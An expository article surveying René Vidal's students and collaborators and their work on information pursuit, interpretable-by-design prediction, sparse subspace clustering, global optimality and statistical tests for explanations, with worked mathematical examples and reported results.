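# René Vidal's students and collaborators: their work on interpretability and learning theory

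## Who the researchers are and which ideas they share

René Vidal is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who works on computer vision, biomedical data and the mathematics of deep learning. According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Rene Esteban Vidal*, he earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2003 under Shankar Sastry with a thesis on subspace clustering, which sorts data points into groups that each lie near their own line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space. From 2004 he taught at Johns Hopkins University, where he was the first director of the Mathematical Institute for Data Science, according to Penn Almanac's *René Vidal*. He moved to Penn on January 1, 2023, and the Vidal Lab now describes his subject as the foundations of deep learning and trustworthy AI.

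Three ideas recur in the work of Vidal and his students and collaborators. Information pursuit explains a prediction by a short chain of questions that a person can follow. Sparse representation describes a piece of data using a few elements from a large set. In work on global optimality, they try to prove that a training procedure has found the best possible solution, in problems where it could easily have got stuck on a worse one. Vidal did not originate all three ideas, and some of the people below were working on theirs before they worked with him.

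### The people

The Vidal Lab's list of former members and their years of study includes five of the seven researchers in the table, all as doctoral students at Johns Hopkins.

| Person | Tie to Vidal | Idea | Present post and work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsan Elhamifar | Doctoral student, 2006–2012 | Sparse representation, subspace clustering | Associate professor, Northeastern University; video of people carrying out multi-step tasks |
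| Chong You | Doctoral student, 2012–2018 | Sparse representation, subspace clustering | Staff research scientist, Google DeepMind; sparsity in large language models |
| Manolis Tsakiris | Doctoral student from 2013, then postdoc until 2017 | Subspaces, studied through algebra | Chinese Academy of Sciences; recovering data whose entries have lost their order |
| Benjamin Haeffele | Doctoral student of Vidal and Eric Young, 2013–2015; research scientist in the lab from 2015 | Global optimality | Uncertain (see below); recent work on medical images |
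| Aditya Chattopadhyay | Doctoral student of Vidal and Donald Geman, 2018–2024 | Information pursuit | Applied scientist, Amazon |
| Donald Geman | Senior collaborator | Information pursuit, before Vidal used it | Professor of applied mathematics, Johns Hopkins; computer vision and computational medicine |
| Jeremias Sulam | Johns Hopkins colleague from October 2018, co-author | Sparse coding, explanation | Associate professor of biomedical engineering, Johns Hopkins, since January 2026; explanation methods, diffusion models, medical imaging |

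Elhamifar, You and Tsakiris all started from the subject of Vidal's own thesis and have since moved some way from it. Ehsan Elhamifar, at Northeastern University, lists papers up to 2026, most of them about following what people do on video and catching their mistakes. You's postdoc, after Johns Hopkins, was at Berkeley with Yi Ma, who had also worked with Vidal on subspaces, so an idea in You's later papers could have come from either Vidal or Ma. On his homepage, You describes his recent work as focused on activation sparsity, which means that only a small share of a network's neurons are nonzero for a given input. His Spark Transformer, a language-model design, keeps 8% of the neurons nonzero in one type of layer, and Google used the design's method for selecting those neurons in its open model Gemma 3n.

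Sources disagree on when Tsakiris finished his doctorate. The lab lists 2017 and the Mathematics Genealogy Project lists 2016. The earlier date looks right, since the lab also lists him as starting a postdoc in 2016. He then moved to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *无标签主成分分析与无标签矩阵补全* (Yao, Peng and Tsakiris, 2024) uses algebraic geometry to show when a data table can be recovered, up to the order of its rows, after the entries within its columns have been shuffled. Liangzu Peng, the second author, is a doctoral student in Vidal's group at Penn, so Tsakiris is still connected to the group.

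Haeffele has probably left the Vidal Lab, but he may still be at Penn. The lab lists him as a former research scientist whose last year was 2025. Penn's robotics centre, the GRASP Lab, lists him as a senior research investigator both on its page for the group, *Vision, Dynamics and Learning Lab*, and in the directory that was online in spring 2026. *Adaptive Stain Normalization for Cross-Domain Medical Histology* (2025) also gave a Penn address for him that October. However, the GRASP Lab's page for the group still places it at Johns Hopkins, which Vidal left in 2023, so the page seems to be poorly maintained. The Vidal Lab's roster is more trustworthy because it gives a definite end date.

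Before he came to Baltimore, Chattopadhyay was a research assistant in Hyderabad, where he developed Grad-CAM++, a popular tool for highlighting the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision. He later argued against this kind of explanation. According to his CV, Vidal and Geman were both his doctoral advisers, and his thesis was titled "An information-theoretic framework for designing interpretable predictors".

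Geman's part in that thesis has a long history. Born in 1943, he was already known for the Gibbs sampler (a standard algorithm for sampling from complicated probability distributions) and for randomised decision trees when he joined Johns Hopkins in 2001, three years before Vidal. The National Academy of Sciences biography of Geman describes his group's approach to computer vision as "twenty questions" or "active testing": the program picks each question about a scene to remove as much of the remaining uncertainty as possible. *Interpretable by Design* (2022), by Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, including Haeffele, Vidal and Geman, states that information pursuit first appeared under the name "active testing", so on this idea Geman influenced Vidal.

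Sulam is a collaborator of Vidal's and was never his student. He took his doctorate at the Technion in Israel under Michael Elad, a leading figure in sparse representation. Before joining Johns Hopkins, he had published on multi-layer sparse coding and its use as a theory of deep networks. Sulam's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists four distinct papers with Vidal, one on optimisation and three on adversarial robustness, meaning a model's resistance to small, malicious changes in its input. None is about explaining predictions, but in 2025 the two men and Chattopadhyay gave a tutorial on "Foundations of Interpretable AI" at two of the main computer-vision conferences. Sulam has also written with You on dictionary learning.

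### Dictionaries, sparsity and subspaces

A computer stores an image, a sound or a medical record as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A dictionary is a collection of vectors, called atoms, from which one builds other vectors as weighted sums. For example, with the atoms a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1), the vector (3, 3) equals 3a + 3b, a + b + 2c, 3c, and infinitely many other combinations. The sparsest of these is 3c, because it uses only one atom. A sparse representation is one that uses only a few atoms of the dictionary.

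With three atoms, anyone can find the sparsest recipe by trial. With 1,000 atoms, there are about eight trillion ways to choose just five, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, Elhamifar and Vidal (2012) used the usual substitute for counting the nonzero weights: they minimised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which a computer can do efficiently. In the example, that sum is 6 for 3a + 3b, 4 for a + b + 2c and 3 for 3c, so the easier criterion also picks 3c. The two criteria do not always agree, and a good deal of theory is about when they do.

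A subspace is a line, a plane, or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. Photographs of one face under changing light lie close to a single low-dimensional subspace, even though each photograph has thousands of pixels. Photographs of several people therefore lie near several subspaces, and subspace clustering sorts the photographs by subspace. Distance is a poor way to sort them because points in the same subspace can be farther apart than points in different ones. For example, (1, 2) and (10, 20) are both on the line y = 2x, but (1, 2) is much closer to (2, 1), which is on the line x = 2y.

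The method of Vidal's thesis, generalised principal component analysis, handles this with algebra. Vidal, Ma and Sastry (2012), in *Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)*, represented all the subspaces at once by polynomials that equal zero on every one of them. For the two lines above, a single polynomial is enough:

p(x, y) = (2x − y)(x − 2y) = 2x² − 5xy + 2y²

The polynomial's degree, 2, is the number of lines. Its gradient (the direction in which it rises fastest) at any data point other than the origin is perpendicular to the line containing that point. For example, the gradient at (1, 2) is (−6, 3), which is perpendicular to (1, 2). So one can fit the polynomial without knowing which line each point belongs to, then use the gradient at each point to find its line. When the number of subspaces is known, fitting requires only solving linear equations.

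The method is elegant, but Elhamifar and Vidal noted that it is sensitive to noise and outliers and that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number and dimensions of the subspaces. Their replacement, sparse subspace clustering, uses the data themselves as the dictionary. They reasoned that the sparsest way to represent a point as a combination of other points will tend to use points from its own subspace.

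### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If a bird in a photograph belongs to one of eight equally likely species, the uncertainty is 3 bits, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. When the probabilities p are unequal, the uncertainty is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possibilities.

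The mutual information between an answer and the species is how much one expects the answer to reduce the uncertainty. Suppose four of the eight species have a yellow belly. Either answer to "does it have a yellow belly?" leaves four candidates, so the question reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, or by exactly 1 bit. If crows are one of the eight, a yes to "is it a crow?" would identify the species, but it comes only one time in eight. The rest of the time seven species remain, at 2.81 bits. The average uncertainty left is 2.46 bits, so this question reduces it by only about 0.54 bits, and it is better to ask about the belly first.

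How much information a question provides also depends on what one already knows. If the yellow-bellied species are exactly the ones with yellow throats, the throat question provides a full bit of information at the start but none after the belly question has been answered. Information pursuit repeats this calculation at every step and asks the question that has the highest mutual information with the label, given the answers so far. Choosing one question at a time does not guarantee the shortest chain of questions, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept this because finding the shortest chain is generally intractable.

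### Local and global minima

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers to make some measure of error, called the objective, as small as possible. Most training methods go downhill in small steps, so they can end up in a valley that isn't the deepest. For example, the function f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x has one valley near x = −1, where its value is about −0.3, and another near x = 1, where it is about 0.3. The first is the global minimum, the lowest point anywhere, and the second is only a local minimum, the lowest among nearby points. A method that starts at x = 2 and takes small downhill steps will stop in the second valley, and no measurement taken nearby would show that a deeper one exists.

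Convex functions don't have this difficulty. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with x². A convex problem also requires the set of allowed solutions to be convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its members. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) includes the standard result that every local minimum of such a problem is global. If some distant point were lower than a local minimum, the straight line from the minimum to that point would slope downwards. The graph would lie on or below that line, so there would be lower points arbitrarily close to the supposed minimum, which therefore could not be a local minimum.

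The same textbook warns that training a deep network is almost never a convex problem. But convexity is only a sufficient condition for every local minimum to be global, not a necessary one. For example, the function (uv − 1)² has its lowest value, zero, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but equals 1 halfway between them, at (0, 0), which is impossible for a convex function. Every local minimum of this function is still global. The surface is level at (0, 0), but it falls as u and v grow together, so the point is a saddle. Products of unknowns like uv make both matrix factorisation (writing a table of numbers as a product of smaller tables) and multi-layer networks non-convex, and the global optimality theorem of Haeffele and Vidal concerns problems of this type.

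### Explaining afterwards or by design

A post-hoc explanation uses a separate procedure to explain a prediction after a model has made it, when the model wasn't designed to be interpretable. If a network labels a photograph "crow", for example, the procedure might produce a heat map of the pixels that seem to have mattered. Such methods are popular because they are convenient and don't affect the model's accuracy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that there is little guarantee that the map reflects how the network actually works. They cite experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which several of these methods behaved much like edge detectors, tracing outlines in the image regardless of the network's parameters.

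A model that is interpretable by design computes its prediction from the explanation. To label a photograph of a crow, it would use the answers to queries such as "is the beak curved?" or "are the feathers black?" and derive "crow" from those answers alone. This guarantees that the explanation matches what the prediction is based on. Someone still has to supply the queries, though, and the guarantee doesn't cover how they are answered. If a separate neural network decides whether the feathers are black, that decision remains as obscure as before.

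### Evidence of influence

A supervisor and a student have many chances to exchange ideas, but one has to read their papers to find out which ideas passed between them and in which direction.

Joint authorship is the most direct evidence of shared ideas, since it shows that Vidal worked on the paper. Examples include *Structured Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (Haeffele, Young and Vidal, 2014) and a 2021 critique of deep subspace clustering by Haeffele, You and Vidal, listed in the dblp bibliography. Joint authorship doesn't show who had the idea, though, and with a co-author as senior as Geman, it may well not have been Vidal.

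A paper that uses the same method or theorem, but that Vidal did not co-write, is better evidence that an idea has spread. Readers can check for such reuse by comparing the algorithms or by looking for the earlier theorem in the later proof. The title of a 2021 paper by Tetali, Harley and Haeffele on factorising wave data includes the phrase "global optimality guarantees", so the paper may be an example, but the title alone is not enough to confirm it.

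A citation is weaker evidence, and its weight depends on why the authors cite the work. Chattopadhyay and colleagues name active testing as the origin of their algorithm, which is strong evidence. A mention in a long list of related work shows little more than that the authors knew of the work.

Similarity between two researchers' ideas is the weakest kind of evidence that one influenced the other. Chong You studied sparse representations with Vidal and now studies neurons whose outputs are mostly zero, but that alone doesn't show that the first led to the second. Sulam's layered sparse coding looks at least as close to Vidal's interests, and he developed it at the Technion under Elad before he came to Johns Hopkins. Sparsity was widely used in signal processing, and people who start from the same literature often arrive at similar ideas independently.

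## Explaining predictions by questions and by statistical tests: Geman, Chattopadhyay and Sulam

Information pursuit began as a way to follow roads in satellite images. In 1996 Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak wrote a program that, given one point on a highway and a direction, tracked the road from there without examining the whole image. Its questions were small filters, each checking one spot for a short stretch of road. At every step the program applied the filter whose result would remove the most uncertainty about the road's position, updated its probabilities and chose again. Geman and Jedynak called this active testing and used it to track highways in southern France for about a hundred kilometres.

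A decision tree, the obvious alternative, has to specify in advance the next question for every possible sequence of answers, so its size can double with each level. Active testing works out only the branch needed for the image at hand, and that branch can be very long. However, it requires a statistical model of how the answers relate to the truth. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that earlier work kept this model simple by assuming that the answers are independent of one another once the truth is known. This assumption is rarely realistic. For instance, two patches of a handwritten 1 both depend on how the writer slants the stroke, so one patch carries information about the other even when the digit is known.

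### The shortest sufficient chain

In 2022 Chattopadhyay and colleagues turned this search procedure into a definition of a good explanation. The user supplies a set Q of queries. A strategy decides, from the answers so far, which query to ask next or whether to stop, and the best strategy solves this problem:

minimise E[number of queries asked], subject to E[D(P(Y | X), P(Y | answers))] ≤ ε

Here X is the input, Y is the label, and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The chain of answers should be as short as possible on average, but it must predict the label almost as well as the whole input would.

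Such a strategy is a decision tree, and the expected number of queries is the tree's average depth. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the tree with the smallest average depth is NP-hard. They showed that a fast method for it would also solve a puzzle already known to be that hard: given a list of triples, decide whether some of them together contain every item exactly once. So information pursuit (IP) settles for the greedy rule:

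next query = argmax I(q(X); Y | answers so far)

where I is mutual information and argmax means the query q for which it is largest.

Suppose an animal is equally likely to be a robin, a penguin, a bat or a dog, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. Asking "Does it have feathers?" splits the four into two pairs and gains 1 bit. "Does it bark?" gains only 2 − ¾ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits, because three times in four the answer is no and three animals remain. "Does it fly?" also gains 1 bit, and the rule allows either of the tied queries. If the first query is about feathers and the answer is yes, the robin and the penguin remain. Asking about barking would now gain nothing, since neither barks, but "Does it fly?" gains the whole remaining bit and identifies the animal. The explanation for "penguin" is then "feathers: yes; flies: no". Every animal takes two queries this way, whereas starting with "Does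 it bark?" would take 2.25 on average.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved that if Q contains every possible yes-or-no question about the label, IP's greedy rule needs on average at most one more query than the best strategy. Real query sets are far less complete. In 2024 Chattopadhyay, Haeffele, Vidal and Geman proved performance bounds under a milder assumption, that at every step some available query has close to an even chance of a yes. If that chance is always between 40% and 60%, and the label determines the answers, each greedy query gains at least 0.97 bits of information about the label.

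### Accuracy and the choice of queries

The 2022 experiments included a set of bird photographs with 200 species and 312 yes-or-no attributes. For a great crested flycatcher, the first five answers established that the bird had a perching shape, an all-purpose beak and a yellow belly, but no yellow on the throat or upperparts. Four species fitted these answers. A query about the breast eliminated two, and one about the back eliminated the tropical kingbird. After nine queries the program was 99% confident. It needed an average of 14.7 queries per bird.

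One would expect a model restricted to such answers to be less accurate than a black box, a network that isn't designed to explain its predictions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured the difference. They also trained networks on the answers to all the queries at once, which shows where the loss in accuracy comes from.

| Task | IP | Network given every answer | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
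| Handwritten digits | 96.78% | 99.15% | 99.83% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 91.02% | 95.10% | 98.83% |
| Items of clothing | 85.60% | 88.43% | 96.70% |
| Bird species | 76.73% | 76.30% | 82.70% |
| News topics | 71.21% | 71.48% | 86.45% |

On birds and news, a network given every answer did no better than IP, so the loss came almost entirely from the queries and not from stopping early. The news queries covered only whether a given word occurred, which discarded word order. On digits, though, most of the small gap came from stopping early. The paper treats explainability as an extra constraint that can be expected to cause some loss, and leaves finding better query sets to future work. I think the chains are also not always usefully short, since a news item took 199 queries on average and nearly all the answers were no.

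The figure of 76.30% for birds comes from a concept bottleneck model, the nearest rival to IP. Introduced by Koh and colleagues in 2020, this kind of model predicts the answers to all the queries and then feeds them to a classifier, usually a linear one that adds up the answers with fixed weights. In their tutorial *Foundations of Interpretable AI*, Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal (2025) object that a linear classifier can't capture every relation between concepts and labels, that a list of weights means little to people outside AI, and that every input of a class gets the same explanation. The last objection seems too strong. The weights are the same for every input of a class, but multiplying each weight by the input's own answer gives contributions that differ from one picture to the next.

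### Training a network to choose the query

The 2022 version of IP was slow because it relied on a generative model, which learns the joint distribution of all the answers and the label. The model included hidden variables for things like slant and lighting, which removed the need to assume that the answers were independent. At each step, the program had to draw many samples of these variables consistent with the answers so far, then use them to estimate the mutual information of every remaining query. One step on a handwritten digit took about 47 seconds. At five steps per digit, the 10,000 standard test images would take about four weeks.

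Variational IP works without the generative model. In *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained two networks together, a querier and a classifier. Given a set of past answers, the querier picks the next query, and the classifier predicts the label from those answers plus the new one. Training adjusts both networks to bring the classifier's prediction as close as possible to P(Y | X), averaged over many random sets of past answers. Later in training, the querier's own choices supply the past answers, so that it trains on the kind of sets it will receive in use.

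The paper's theorem states that a perfect solution to this training problem selects exactly the queries that IP would. To see why, suppose the classifier is perfect. For a given history s of answers, the average remaining error after query q is

I(X; Y | s) − I(q(X); Y | s)

The first term is all the information about the label that the input could still provide, and it is the same for every query. The error is therefore smallest for the query with the largest second term, which is the one the greedy rule picks. The theorem applies only to ideal functions and to histories that can occur in training, so a real network may select different queries.

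In practice the loss was small. On a score that averages accuracy over chains of different lengths, variational IP came slightly behind the generative version on digits (0.956 against 0.964), birds and news, and ahead on the other two tasks. It was also about 400 times faster than the generative version on digits, taking 0.11 seconds a step. Its lead in accuracy was larger in simulated medical diagnosis, where after 20 questions about symptoms it picked the right disease from 200 in 68% of cases, against 56% for a generative rival. The generative rival did slightly better on two smaller datasets, with about 500 training cases each. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had predicted this, because variational IP trains two networks, which need a lot of data.

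### Who writes the queries, and who answers them

If the user writes the queries, the explanation is in the user's own language, which is much of the appeal. But labelling thousands of images with hundreds of attributes is expensive, and the user may leave out something the task needs. In 2024 Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal used a language model to write the queries. To answer them, they started from CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits a picture, and trained a small network that answers each query in 0.04 seconds.

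Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, learned which queries to use from a pool of about 300,000 phrases. The learned lists beat those written by a language model on all six image collections but still did worse than black-box networks. They also did slightly better than four concept bottleneck models, with 68.02% against at most 67.91% on one set of 100 classes. I don't put much weight on that comparison because it allowed 823 queries per image and used graded scores as answers, which Kolek and colleagues themselves consider hard to interpret.

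Wrong answers are a more serious problem. In one of their examples, the program correctly identifies a jellyfish even though CLIP wrongly answers yes to "anemone" during the questioning. The 2022 paper partly addresses this by training its generative model on the answers that a network actually gave, including mistakes, so that the final probabilities allow for a typical error rate. This makes the prediction less vulnerable to wrong answers, but the reader still sees a false statement in the explanation. Kolek and colleagues list the problem as a limitation and call for better answering models.

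Chest radiology reports are an easier case because the evidence is already in words. In 2025, Ge, Chan, Messina and Vidal applied variational IP to them, using queries from a pool of 591,920 facts that language models helped extract from 227,827 reports. The program classifies a radiologist's written report, so it explains predictions made from the text, not from the X-ray.

### Conformal information pursuit for language models

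A language model can also ask the questions itself, in a conversation. In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025) took the label probabilities directly from the model by comparing its scores for each candidate answer. Such probabilities are often badly calibrated. For example, a model might give 95% to answers that are right only 60% of the time. In games of 20 Questions, entropies computed from these probabilities stayed roughly constant as answers came in, so they were little help in choosing the next question.

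The remedy is to count the labels in a prediction set, which contains every label to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Conformal prediction chooses the threshold using calibration cases, where the correct label is known, so that the set contains the correct label in, say, 90% of cases. An overconfident model sometimes gives the correct label a tiny probability, so the threshold has to be low, which makes the sets larger. The size of the set therefore reflects how the model performed on the calibration cases.

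A theorem by Correia and colleagues connects this size to entropy:

H(Y | X) < λ + (1 − α′) log E[|C(X)|]

where |C(X)| is the number of labels in the set, and λ and α′ depend on the permitted share of misses, the number of labels and the number of calibration cases. Conformal IP asks the query that is expected to leave the smallest set. Strictly, the bound requires a threshold calibrated for the exact history of answers, but with |Q| queries there are roughly |Q|^k histories of length k. Chan and colleagues therefore calibrate one threshold per length on sampled histories. The guarantee holds on average over those and may fail for the conversation in progress.

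Their main test used 20 animals, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, generated its own questions. The comparison included Uncertainty of Thought, a method that looks several questions ahead but accepts only yes-or-no answers.

| Method | Form of answers | Average number of questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thought | Yes or no | 13.57 | 57% |
| IP | Yes or no | 11.40 | 31% |
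| Conformal IP | Yes or no | 11.87 | 37% |
| IP | Free text | 10.04 | 65% |
| Conformal IP | Free text | 10.58 | 83% |

Conformal IP has the best result, but free-text answers improved its accuracy more than prediction sets did. Switching from yes-or-no to free-text answers raised its accuracy by 46 points, while switching from ordinary to conformal IP added 6 points with yes-or-no answers and 18 with free text. Even the 18-point gain is uncertain, because the accuracy of ordinary IP with free text had a standard deviation of 18 points over five runs. With yes-or-no answers, looking ahead was clearly better than conformal IP. With free-text answers and questions from a fixed list of 85 attributes, conformal IP beat random questions only for the first six turns.

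Chan and colleagues also tested conformal IP on 615 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing material, with one language model as the doctor and another as the patient. It was more accurate than ordinary IP at every step in internal medicine and paediatrics, and about equally accurate in neurology, where they had only 36 cases for calibration. They built the queries from facts in each patient's record, so every query had an answer, which made the task easier than a real consultation would be.

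### The dispute over post-hoc explanation

Chattopadhyay had earlier co-authored Grad-CAM++, a post-hoc method, meaning one that explains the predictions of an already trained network. The late layers of an image network contain maps of where each learned pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM++ weights each map by how strongly the pattern would raise the score of the predicted class, then adds the maps into a heat map. Its predecessor, Grad-CAM, averaged this effect over the whole map. Grad-CAM++ weights the positions separately, which helps when a picture contains several objects of the same kind. By 2023, Chattopadhyay and his colleagues were questioning the reliability of post-hoc methods, and they listed another of his early papers, on attribution in neural networks, among them.

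Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal presented both approaches in tutorials in June and October 2025. In their shared introduction, they give several reasons for wanting interpretability. AI systems increasingly make decisions that affect people's lives, and regulators in Europe and the United States have begun to ask for explanations. Training minimises a mathematical error, but aims such as ethics, fairness and safety are hard to write as a formula, and the world can change after training. They also expect interpretable systems to win users' trust and so be used more widely. In his part, Vidal adds that deep learning is now common in safety-critical applications, and Sulam mentions auditing a model that recommends loans.

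Their main objection to post-hoc methods is that nobody knows the true explanation of a black box's prediction, so a proposed explanation cannot be checked against it. In the October slides, Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that faithfulness, meaning agreement with how the model actually reached its decision, is very difficult to guarantee. One can delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's score drops, but this is only a proxy for faithfulness.

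The 2022 paper tried to compare IP with post-hoc methods directly. For each image, it took as many patches from a post-hoc method's ranking as IP had used, and measured how well those patches alone predicted the label. IP scored 96.78% on digits, against 87.98% for the best rival, but lost on clothing by 85.60% to 88.36%. IP chooses its patches to do well on this measure, so its win on digits is weak evidence about which explanation is more faithful to a given network. IP's advantage is the guarantee that comes from its construction, but that guarantee covers only IP's own predictions, so IP cannot explain a more accurate black box that a hospital already uses.

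### Sulam's tests

Sulam works on post-hoc explanations and tries to give their scores a precise statistical meaning. He starts from the Shapley value, a 1953 formula for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. Applied to a prediction, it credits each feature with the change it makes to the model's output when it is added, averaged over all the orders in which the features can be added. Suppose the output is 0 with neither of two features, 0.6 with the first alone, 0.2 with the second alone and 1 with both. The first feature adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its value is 0.7, and the same calculation gives the second feature 0.3.

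Running a model "without a feature" is hard to define, because the model needs a complete input. One can replace the missing feature with values drawn independently of the known features, or with values that are plausible given them. In the tutorial, Sulam uses the example of a mortality model that ignores body-mass index. The first method gives the index no credit, but the second can give it some, because the index is correlated with waist size, which the model uses. Sulam advises using the first method to describe the model and the second to describe the data.

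In 2023 Jacopo Teneggi, Sulam and others linked the Shapley value to hypothesis testing. For each step in the average, they test whether adding the feature changes the distribution of the model's output. They proved that the expected p-value is at most 1 minus the expected contribution. A contribution of 0.98 implies an average p-value of at most 0.02, but a contribution of 0.3 gives a bound of 0.7, which is too weak to show whether the feature has an effect.

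Teneggi and Sulam's *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting* (2024) tests concepts directly, without using the Shapley value. One example in the tutorial is a picture classified as "cat" that also contains a piano. The null hypothesis is that the piano doesn't matter given that the image contains a cute mammal, meaning that the model's output has the same distribution whether or not one holds "piano" fixed along with the other chosen concepts.

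To test this, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, a generator produces two versions of the image's internal representation, one with the piano held fixed and one without, and the gambler stakes part of the wealth on the first getting the higher score for "cat". If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair and no betting strategy makes a profit on average. If the piano matters, the scores differ systematically and a good strategy makes the wealth grow. Under Ville's inequality, the chance of ever multiplying one's money by 20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20, so the test rejects the null hypothesis at level 0.05 when the wealth reaches 20. A gambler who stakes half the wealth at even odds in each round passes 20 after eight straight wins, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, but loses money if only half the bets win.

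Because the inequality covers the whole game, one can check after every round and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Doing this would invalidate an ordinary significance test. Concepts that matter more tend to reach 20 sooner, so the stopping times can be used to rank concepts by importance.

This answers part of the complaint about faithfulness. One can limit the rate of false alarms without knowing the true explanation, and the test applies to the black box that people actually use. But it depends on the generator, because unrealistic samples could produce a difference unrelated to the piano. A rejection shows that a concept affects the output but not how the model combines it with everything else, whereas an IP chain contains all the information behind the prediction. Vidal leaves the choice open in his part of the tutorial. His closing questions include whether to define interpretability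 by hypothesis tests on features, by the smallest sufficient set of features, or by causes, and whether to judge an explanation by how well people can predict the model's label from it.

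## Describing data by a few elements: Elhamifar, Tsakiris, You and concept dictionaries

Sparse subspace clustering also looks for a small set that is enough for a purpose. But the set consists of data points, and its purpose is to reproduce another data point, not to predict a label. For each point yᵢ, Elhamifar and Vidal solve this problem:

minimise Σⱼ |cᵢⱼ|, subject to yᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ yⱼ and cᵢᵢ = 0

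The weight cᵢⱼ is how much of point j goes into point i. The last condition rules out the useless solution in which each point is described only by itself.

The points x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (2, 0) lie on one line, and y₁ = (1, 1) and y₂ = (2, 2) lie on another. Any combination of the other three points that equals x₂ must have a second coordinate of zero, so the contributions of y₁ and y₂ must cancel. For instance, 2x₁ + 2y₁ − y₂ equals x₂, and the absolute values of its weights sum to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The smallest possible sum is 2, from x₂ = 2x₁. The combinations with the smallest sums for the other points are x₁ = ½x₂, y₂ = 2y₁ and y₁ = ½y₂.

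The second step turns the weights into a graph. Points i and j get a link of strength |cᵢⱼ| + |cⱼᵢ|, so they are linked even if only one is used to represent the other. Here x₁ and x₂ have a link of strength 2.5, y₁ and y₂ have another, and nothing connects the two pairs. Finally, spectral clustering cuts the graph where links are weak. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix of link strengths to give each point new coordinates, which place strongly linked points close together, and then groups the points by distance. A few wrong links have little effect on the grouping if they are weak.

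### When the method works

The example worked because the two lines are independent, meaning that their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. Elhamifar and Vidal proved that when the subspaces are independent and the points span each one, the first step never picks a point from the wrong subspace, however the points are spread.

The guarantee no longer holds with a third line in the same plane, such as the one containing z₁ = (1, −1) and z₂ = (2, −2). Now x₂ = ½y₂ + ½z₂, and these weights sum to only 1, so the method links x₂ to both of the wrong lines. The weights are small because y₂ and z₂ are long vectors. Elhamifar and Vidal therefore suggest scaling all points to length 1. After scaling, the weights sum to 1 if x₂ is written using its own line and about 1.41 if it is written using the other two.

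For subspaces that meet only at the origin, they proved that the method still succeeds if

max σ > √d · cos θ

where d is the dimension of the subspace, θ is the smallest angle between it and any other, and σ measures how well d of its points spread out in all its directions. For a plane containing two perpendicular data points, σ is 1 and the other subspaces must be more than 45° away. If the best pair is only 60° apart, σ drops to 0.71 and the required angle rises to 60°. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed at smaller angles too.

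The method also needs enough data. Reproducing a point in a d-dimensional subspace generally takes d other points from that subspace, so a person with only one or two photographs in the collection may have too few to reproduce any one of them. For noisy data, Elhamifar and Vidal added two error terms to the problem, one for small errors everywhere and one for a few large errors. In 2012 the method outperformed competing methods at sorting faces and at separating moving objects in video, but Elhamifar and Vidal did not yet have guarantees for corrupted data.

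Large datasets were a further difficulty, because there is one optimisation problem per point and each involves all the other points. With 100,000 points, there are about ten billion possible weights. In 2016 Chong You, then Vidal's student, published an algorithm with Li, Robinson and Vidal that solves each problem on a small working set of points and then checks whether any point outside it would help. Because a very sparse graph can break one subspace into several pieces, they also added the squares of the weights to the objective, which spreads the weight over more points from the same subspace.

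### Elhamifar: from representative points to mistakes on video

Elhamifar kept the idea of describing each data point using others in the same collection, but changed what had to be sparse. His 2012 method with Guillermo Sapiro and Vidal penalised the number of different points used across all the descriptions, so the whole collection had to share the same few. Those points serve as its representatives, such as a handful of frames that summarise a video. A later version needs only a table of the differences between items, so the items no longer have to be vectors in subspaces.

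In 2019 Elhamifar and Zwe Naing used subset selection to find the key steps of a task from many videos of people doing it, without labels for the steps. Their program first learned a set of recurring visual states. It then chose a small subset of states that represented all the videos and followed a consistent order, which was a new requirement because a set of representatives has no order.

The connection between Elhamifar's work and sparse subspace clustering is easy to document up to 2019 but weak after that. In 2024, Elhamifar and colleagues trained a model to detect errors using first-person videos of people preparing food correctly. It learns prototypes of each step and flags moments that differ too much from them. A prototype resembles a representative, but the network learns it instead of selecting it from the data.

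### Tsakiris: from outliers to shuffled data

Manolis Tsakiris worked on finding a single subspace when some points lie outside it. The standard method, principal component analysis (PCA), picks the subspace with the smallest sum of squared distances to the points. Squaring gives distant points a lot of influence, so outliers can pull the estimate away from the true subspace.

Tsakiris and Vidal (2015), in *Dual Principal Component Pursuit*, looked instead for a direction b perpendicular to as many points as possible:

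minimise Σᵢ |b · xᵢ|, subject to ‖b‖ = 1

Suppose three points lie at (1, 0) and an outlier lies at (0.6, 0.8). PCA's best line tilts almost 10° towards the outlier. In the new problem, the objective is 0.8 at b = (0, 1), all of it from the outlier, and is higher for every other direction. The line perpendicular to b is exactly the horizontal axis, so the outlier has no effect on the fitted line.

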